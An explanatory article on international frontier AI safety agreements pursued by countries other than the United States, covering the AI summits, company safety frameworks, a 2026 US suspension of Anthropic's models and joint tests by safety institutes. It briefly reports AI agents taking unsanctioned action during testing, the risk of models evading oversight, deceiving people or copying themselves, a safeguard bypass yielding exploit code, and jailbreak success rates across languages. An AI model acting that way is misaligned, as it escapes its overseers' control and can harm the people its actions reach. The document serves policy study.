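# International agreements on frontier AI safety led by countries other than the United States

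## Frontier AI, the countries that control it and the agreements others can make

International agreements on frontier AI safety are promises and rules through which governments try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these systems, so other governments that want to restrain the developers are dealing with companies outside their jurisdiction. Much of the diplomacy has still come from these other governments. Britain hosted the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the European Union passed a law in 2024 that applies to foreign developers. Between September and November 2026, groups of governments issued several new declarations, some of which are still open for signature.

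### Frontier models and their risks

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. A general-purpose model is trained on a very large body of data and can do many different tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats the frontier as the general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. Legislators need a more precise definition, and some have based theirs on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25. Both thresholds are proxies for ability, which is harder to measure.

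The agreements mostly address two kinds of danger, one of which is misuse. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by the American developer Anthropic, describes the company's model Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human specialists. An attacker with unrestricted use of such a model could break into systems that were previously beyond reach. A model might also help a state or a small group develop a biological weapon that they could not have made alone.

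The other danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For Schwab and colleagues, this includes systems that resist human oversight or repeatedly improve themselves. There is some early evidence of smaller failures of this sort. They report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

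A model acquires its dangerous abilities in training, and every product that uses the model inherits them. Rules for the hospitals or banks that deploy a model therefore apply only after it has those abilities. To act earlier, a government has to influence what the developer does.

### Where the computing power, money and models are

Commentators often put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at 90%. *Capability club*, a European Council on Foreign Relations essay written shortly before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, uses that figure for supercomputing capacity. It matches *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which located about 75% of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. A newer estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, is based on customs records and domestic production figures. It puts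 the American share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. The first estimate counts known computing clusters and the second tracks chips, so the drop from 90% to 82% is not evidence that other countries have been catching up.

Location is also a poor guide to control. American companies will help operate the enormous campus planned for Abu Dhabi, for instance. The American lead over China is even wider when measured by ownership. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That 5% excludes both smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate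 is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, and including them would raise the Chinese share to perhaps 7 or 8%.

Investment is more lopsided. In 2025 private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies, $12.4 billion into Chinese ones and $5.9 billion into British ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The American sum is about 83% of the world total; the whole of Europe drew $20.9 billion. The Chinese figure understates national investment because it omits state money, and government funds there put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Counting public money does not close the gap for the middle powers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) compares the more than $700 billion that five American companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026 with the EU's programme for AI "gigafactories", which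 has up to €10 billion in public money and aims to attract at least €20 billion more.

For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. These counts come from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, and they rise as it adds older models. By September 2026, South Korea's science ministry was citing 59, 35 and 8 for the top three countries. A notable model is not necessarily a leading one. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

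The distance may have shrunk since. In 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Kimi K3, the open-weight model Moonshot announced in July, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own results. China is thus a distant second in chips and money but only months behind in what its models can do. An agreement that somehow restrained every American developer and no Chinese one would gain a limited amount of time, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

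### Who counts as a middle power

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, urged the "middle powers" to work together in a widely shared speech at Davos in January 2026. The term is convenient but badly defined. Scholars of international relations variously define it by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or what a state calls itself. Writers on AI often mean only the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. ECFR's examples are the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) prefers "non-great powers", which includes small states that hold an important piece of the supply chain.

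Schwab and colleagues object that a test of wealth excludes countries whose rules matter. They note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the study's sample. They instead define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but can affect how companies deploy their models through its market, regional influence or lawmaking. Some countries are still hard to classify. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, though below the 10^26 threshold on estimated compute. Britain counts as a middle power because the definition goes by where a developer has its headquarters, but Epoch AI's database lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British.

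The broad sense of "middle power", a country with real economic or diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China, is the more useful one for diplomacy. Such countries do not all want the same thing. According to ECFR's essay, most of them were uninterested in joint regulation and would rather develop AI together; it cited Japan's innovation-minded AI law and India's light-touch approach. A coalition for safety therefore has to be assembled from among the middle powers, because their shared predicament does not create one by itself.

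### What a coalition can sign or enact

Five kinds of instrument recur, and they differ most in what happens when someone breaks them.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration: a political text that governments sign | Signatory governments, politically but not in law | Criticism and some loss of standing |
| Company commitment: a developer's voluntary public promise | The company, by its own word | Bad publicity; a legal claim only if the promise also misled customers or investors, or entered a contract |
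| Network of technical bodies: government institutes that share tests and findings | The member institutes, on the terms they agreed; developers owe the network nothing | Usually no penalty; members can stop sharing |
| Domestic law with effects abroad | Any company that sells in the country or bloc, wherever it has its headquarters | Fines, orders to change or withdraw a product, loss of the market |
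| Treaty | The states that ratify it; companies only through those states' own laws | Whatever remedies the text provides; after a serious breach, other parties may be able to suspend it |

Declarations and treaties are promises between states, but the conduct they are meant to restrain is that of companies, so a government has to turn those promises into rules for companies. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If thirty countries ratified a ban on some dangerous kind of training, a laboratory in San Francisco would remain free to do it unless those countries found a way to deter it. One possible source of leverage is Liu's example of the Dutch firm ASML, whose lithography machines are essential to making advanced chips.

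Domestic law can bind foreign AI developers without their home country's consent by attaching duties to sales. A company that wants European customers, for example, has to accept European rules. This leverage depends on how much the company wants to sell there, and it is weakest over a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

Networks of technical bodies have the least legal weight of the five, but they matter because a government that does not know what a model can do cannot regulate it sensibly or tell whether others are keeping an agreement. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House analysis in which the obstacles to coordination include private ownership of data on model capabilities, great-power rivalry and institutions that cannot enforce. Testing bodies with good access would at least remove the first obstacle.

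Middle powers have so far written many provisions on AI safety but made few of them legally binding. Schwab and colleagues surveyed official texts adopted or published by 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions: the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Germany, France, Canada, Peru, Chile, Brazil, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Australia. They looked for provisions in four areas: duties to assess systemic risk, evaluation of models, prohibitions and the means of detecting breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. However, only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it is capable of, so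 enforcement mostly has to wait until harm occurs.

The 22% figure needs careful interpretation because the survey deliberately includes strategies, guidance and proposals, which were never going to be binding. The survey also generally counts each section of a text as one provision, regardless of its importance, and leaves out defence and national security. A more reliable finding is that none of these jurisdictions outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Many have set up bodies to study models, but almost none of those bodies has the power to act on its findings.

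### The suspension of June 2026

The US government, by contrast, was able to cut off worldwide access to a frontier model in one evening. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reported that the legal basis was the Commerce Department's national security export controls, which can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check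 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but objected to the procedure. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

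The government restored access for US users first, approving Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions recorded in the commerce secretary's letter: Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with Washington on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI had also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so the government's intervention was not confined to Anthropic.

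Some European lawmakers called the power a "kill switch". The order covered everyone abroad, including allied governments' own staff. It applied to British users even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Brookings cites the episode as proof that the danger of dependence is real, and argues for pooled investment that would give middle powers alternatives at the points that matter most. That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns access rather than safety. A strong safety agreement would need someone to have this same ability to stop a model within hours on suspicion of danger. In this case one government acted alone, without explaining its grounds in its letter, and no coalition of middle powers has comparable legal power over the developer.

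In Schwab and colleagues' account, the policy analyst Anton Leicht concludes that middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier development and instead govern how their own societies use the models. Schwab and colleagues are less pessimistic. They doubt that these states, acting individually, can write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, but think they can build testing and reporting systems to support such treaties. Much depends on whether the states have leverage together that none has alone. What can a coalition without the United States change about how companies build and release frontier AI? And can it bring in China, whose models are close enough to the leading ones that they could undo much of what the coalition achieves?

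## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments and AI developers meet to discuss AI at a series of summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. No treaty underlies the summits, and each host has a large say in its summit's agenda.

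The four summits produced seven main government texts, none of which has legal force. Only two of them were joined by all three of the United States, Britain and China.

| Text | Governments that joined | US | UK | China | Content on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control |
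| Bletchley statement on safety testing, 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Governments and developers to work together on testing |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Developers' "particular responsibility"; no specific dangers |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Cooperation on the science of AI safety |
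| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Two kinds of dangerous ability; a plan to define thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | A brief acknowledgement of the earlier summits |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations as of 21 February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

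The statement on safety testing is a chair's summary of a session, so "yes" in that row means that the government took part.

### Bletchley Park

Britain gave its AI Safety Summit a narrow subject. The UK government (2023) presented the outcome as a world-first agreement on frontier AI that included both the United States and China. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments recognised both misuse and loss of control as dangers of the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They thought part of the difficulty was that nobody fully understood the models' capabilities, which made them hard to predict.

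The governments' commitments were much milder than this diagnosis. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop their own policies, while recognising that national approaches might differ. They assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous abilities. No government promised to restrict what a developer could build. Still, in the declaration the Chinese government publicly accepted, alongside the American and British governments, that loss of control was a real danger. Neither of the later summit texts that China joined contains a comparable statement.

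A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the EU, but not China, as participants, along with the leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's new AI Safety Institute that access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

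### The three government texts from Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit produced three texts, which differ in content and membership, though people often refer to "the Seoul Declaration" as if it were the only one. All three appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

National leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. The signatories were the EU and the same ten countries that had joined the testing session at Bletchley: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", so the agenda had already begun to widen. On frontier AI, they did little more than recognise developers' responsibility and take note of separate company promises.

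The same leaders attached the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science to their declaration. They supported the creation of government institutes for testing and research, and listed ways the institutes might work together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building joint evaluations. They also wanted an international network to connect the institutes.

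The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May had more signatories and was much more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU described two abilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help a terrorist group or other non-state actor to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without mitigation. They hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. They also accepted a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their own countries.

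That plan is the closest the summits have come to an agreed capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra safeguards apply. China was not part of it, as the law firm Freshfields noted at the time. Brazil and Ireland, which had been at Bletchley, were also missing, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. The Paris statement nine months later contained no thresholds and did not mention the plan.

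### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The most detailed text from Seoul was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges by companies. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen developers had agreed to them. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

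A copy of the commitments in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents, sets out a procedure that each company should follow:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers the results of outside evaluations where it thinks them appropriate.
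2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them and gives concrete examples, and it checks how close each model has come.
3. It describes the safeguards that would keep the risk below those thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its unreleased weights (the trained parameters) from theft.
4. It decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may carry on only if it judges that the remaining risk would be below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
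5. It publishes a safety framework focused on severe risks, due by the Paris summit, and reports publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments. It may hold back information that would increase the risk or reveal too much that is commercially sensitive.

Suppose a company considers it intolerable for a model to give an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon. If tests show that its new model can do this, the company has to add safeguards, perhaps by training the model to refuse such requests, and then test again. If testers can still get the help, the company can't release the model. It has also promised to stop developing the model if it sees no way to reduce the risk.

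On paper, this goes further than anything governments signed at the summits. It covers development as well as sale, so it applies to a model that a company keeps for its own use, which would be hard to cover with a rule about market access. It also gives others a published standard for judging the company.

The weakness is that the company itself chooses the threshold, tests the model and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It should seek advice on thresholds from "trusted actors" such as its home government, but does not have to follow their advice. It may also change its approach if it says so publicly and gives reasons.

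The role of home governments matters particularly to middle powers. Under the commitments, companies should share details too sensitive to publish with a group that includes their home government, defined as the government of the country where they have their headquarters. For nine of the original sixteen companies, that is the US government. Britain and South Korea brokered the commitments, but neither gained a right of access to American laboratories.

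Many companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Sixteen companies had made the original promise and others had joined since, so more than a quarter of the signatories had apparently missed the February 2025 deadline by at least ten months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025), part of a comparison of leading developers, found no public safety framework for three companies.

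The existing frameworks scored poorly, with a median of about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of its peers would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. Nearly half of the marks were for things that no company was yet doing fully. The scores measure the quality of the documents, not how carefully companies test their models, since a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice and a detailed framework may go unread.

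Vagueness seriously weakens the fourth step, though, because a promise to stop at a threshold means little if the threshold is unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the commitments so loosely worded that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would decide, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

Companies also have gaps in what they look for. The Future of Life Institute checked how each company would identify dangers it had not anticipated. Anthropic's policy specified no step before release for finding new kinds of risk, although the company tested its models by attacking them and paid outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI mentioned similar measures in its framework. These methods can reveal unexpected risks, but they are not a systematic search.

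The frameworks have nevertheless become more important since Seoul because legislators have begun to use them. Legislators can require documents that companies first wrote voluntarily, and regulators can then check them.

### Paris

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and organised it with India. The version of the final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The statement's main priorities were wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international coordination. Founding members launched a platform for "public interest" AI, and participants welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to study AI's energy use.

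The Paris summit statement barely covered frontier risk. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. The only specific risk they undertook to keep addressing in that passage was to the integrity of information. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophic harm. Companies were due to publish their frameworks by this summit, and ministers had hoped to have proposals for thresholds by then, but the statement contains no assessment of either.

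China signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain refused, although both had joined every earlier government text. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gave the French presidency's count of 61 signatory countries and reported that the United States and Britain cited national interests and concerns about regulation. Both governments had changed hands since the Seoul summit, so the refusals probably reflected more than the wording of France's text.

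The American and British refusals to sign weakened the role of the summits. The United States, which had most of the leading developers, had shown that it could stay out of a joint statement with few consequences, and the United Kingdom, which founded the series, had stayed out too. The refusals did not remove any safety obligation from American companies. China's signature does not show that it had become readier than the United States to restrain frontier developers, because the text asked for no such restraint.

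### New Delhi

India called its summit the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, energy efficiency, science and access to AI resources. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed this as a decisive move away from "theoretical hazards" and towards spreading the benefits of AI. Only five months later, testers reported AI agents acting against real systems, which undercuts the description of the hazards as theoretical.

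The declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, after the meeting had ended. The United States and Britain returned as signatories, and China remained one. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) also lists Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, making the signatories a more varied group than those of most diplomatic texts on AI.

The New Delhi declaration largely dropped frontier AI safety, the subject with which the summit series had begun. The words "frontier" and "safety" do not appear in it, while "voluntary" appears ten times. A short passage on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. It also introduces the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that countries can adapt. The collection could be useful to a regulator with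 few staff, but it places no demands on the companies that build the most capable models. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

Companies made two new promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under one, participants will gather evidence about how people actually use AI, in order to inform policy, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. This promise is modest and sensible, but it has little to do with the Seoul commitments, under which a company might have to abandon a model.

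Some participants hoped the New Delhi summit would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI and keep its benefits from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). They left with mixed feelings because the week had brought plenty of investment but few binding commitments.

### Why safety left the agenda

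Time noted during the New Delhi summit that governments had originally designed the series to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. Governments never formally abandoned that purpose at any of the meetings, but it faded as the summits moved from one host to the next, in large part because of the way hosts work.

A government that puts money and prestige into a summit wants something for itself, as the Swiss planning for Geneva shows unusually clearly. In a released government paper, the Swiss communications office (BAKOM, 2026) argued that a summit would strengthen Geneva at a time of crisis for international organisations and draw attention to Swiss work on AI, including a language model that two Swiss universities were training. These aims are legitimate, but a country can achieve all of them without any progress on frontier risk. Each new host also has a reason to choose a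 new theme and little reason to follow up on work the previous host left unfinished, such as the Seoul ministers' thresholds.

Hosts also like long lists of signatories, which are easy to count and announce. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, predicted at least 70 signatories when the public knew very little about the text. His ministry reported 88 on 21 February. Three days later it announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A host that measures success this way will tend to remove whatever a government might refuse to sign, and after Paris, India knew that the United States was willing to refuse.

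The number of signatories cannot fully explain the difference, however. The Seoul Declaration, signed by ten countries and the EU, contains less about specific dangers than the Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed a day later. The Bletchley Declaration described catastrophic risk frankly even though it had both American and Chinese support. A large and divided group can apparently agree that a danger exists if the host insists on discussing it. Agreeing on where to set limits may be harder, since China did not join the only text with a plan for thresholds. These patterns are tentative because there are only seven texts, and they differ in many other ways.

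### What the series has built

The summits look better when judged by the projects that grew up around them. Britain announced two in connection with Bletchley that have outlasted the summit's declaration, including what ministers told the UK Parliament was the world's first AI Safety Institute. Other governments founded their own institutes, and at Seoul ten countries and the EU backed the network through which institutes would later test models together. These institutes give governments staff who can examine developers' claims, even in years when the summit focuses on something else.

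The other project, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was a report on the state of the science that became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It is meant to give policymakers a "shared science-based understanding" of frontier risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

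Such a report matters most to governments without their own experts, which would otherwise depend on what developers tell them. It cannot make anyone act, and the New Delhi Declaration, issued in the same month as the second edition, does not mention the report. But if governments decide to negotiate thresholds, they will have a common account of the evidence to start from.

Wider membership is an achievement too. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries at Bletchley, while the Indian embassy's list for New Delhi includes twelve. Many of the newcomers have no frontier developer and little influence over one, and access to AI concerns them more immediately than the training of models in California. Their presence could still help with safety later, because attackers can use a dangerous model against any country, and a rule about which models may be sold is stronger when more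 countries adopt it. So far, the summits have not asked their new members to adopt such a rule.

The company frameworks may turn out to be the most useful result of the summits. Britain and South Korea could not order American developers to write down the point at which they would stop, but they had a summit, a deadline and press attention, and most of the leading developers complied. This shows that middle powers can change what frontier companies do. The method is limited, however, because the companies still decide what the frameworks contain and whether they have followed them.

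### Geneva 2027

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the programme and bring in participants. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about CHF 6 million. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

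The minister in charge, Albert Rösti, wants little regulation. He believes that strict rules would hold back innovation and that companies should take much of the responsibility themselves, according to Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. In July 2026 he described minimal governance as a task for the United Nations, and he would like the industry to create a scheme to certify companies with good practices. But he has also said that Switzerland wants to set up stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). A permanent process could address one of the main faults of the series by keeping track of promises made at earlier summits.

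In October 2026, members of the Swiss parliament from all six parliamentary groups filed motions asking the government to work at Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. The standards would depend on what a model can do and what effects it has. The members also wanted Switzerland to support an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. In November the government said it was ready to accept the motions but gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*. The National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, was due to vote on them next. That same month the government rejected a separate motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared some of the concerns behind it, as Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt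 ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported.

If parliament adopts the motions, the Geneva summit could resume the work on thresholds that lapsed after Seoul and draw on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026. The government would have to pursue standards at the summit, but it could not make other countries agree to them. Switzerland plans to invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. This need not count against the meeting, since ministers wrote the most specific text on frontier risk at Seoul.

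## The international network of AI safety institutes

On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments had backed at Seoul. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the nine countries as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy signed it but take part only through the EU. The membership was the same in July 2026. China and India have founded similar institutes but do not belong to the network.

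In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with AI. The Trump administration had already dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent agency, the standards body NIST, later dropped the word from the name of its industry consortium, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The British announcement does not mention American preferences, but they probably played a part. The new name also describes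 the network's work quite accurately, since its joint tests have mostly been about measurement methods.

The institutes have very different budgets. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) compares £360 million of government backing for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with about $10 million for the US CAISI in 2026. The British figure evidently covers several years. Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million (about $88 million), nearly nine times CAISI's.

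### The joint tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, mainly to see whether they would get the same results. One benchmark contained school mathematics problems, another tested reading comprehension and included some unanswerable questions, and the third covered fourteen languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

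Singapore's mathematics score was initially 89.9%, compared with 96.4% in the American test. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to the way their software extracted answers and to limits on how much reasoning the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, while Britain's was 94.8%.

The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked the model to reason step by step, and got a score of 82.7%. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got 77.5% and 73.3%. None of these results was a mistake, because a model's measured ability depends on how hard the tester tries to bring it out. But if an agreement had required extra safeguards at 80%, the same model would have crossed the threshold only in the American test.

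The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards worked in languages other than English. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits Singapore, Japan and Britain with leading it. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, but the United States is not among the listed participants. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, Australia and Japan repeated those in Mandarin and Japanese, and the institutes divided the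 grading by language. Another AI model also graded the answers.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and the gap was largest for jailbreaking. In Japan's own tests, 63.7% of jailbreak attempts on one model succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, often because it accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice.

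The human graders did not always agree either. In one example, a French and an English answer about disabling copyright protection had much the same content, but the French grader thought the detail was usable and the English grader did not. The Canadian team, judging Cantonese answers by Canadian law, found that some prompts no longer described wrongdoing. The copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, for example, had expired in Canada. Countries can more easily agree on a common test of whether a model helps with a nerve agent than of whether it helps with offences that their laws define differently.

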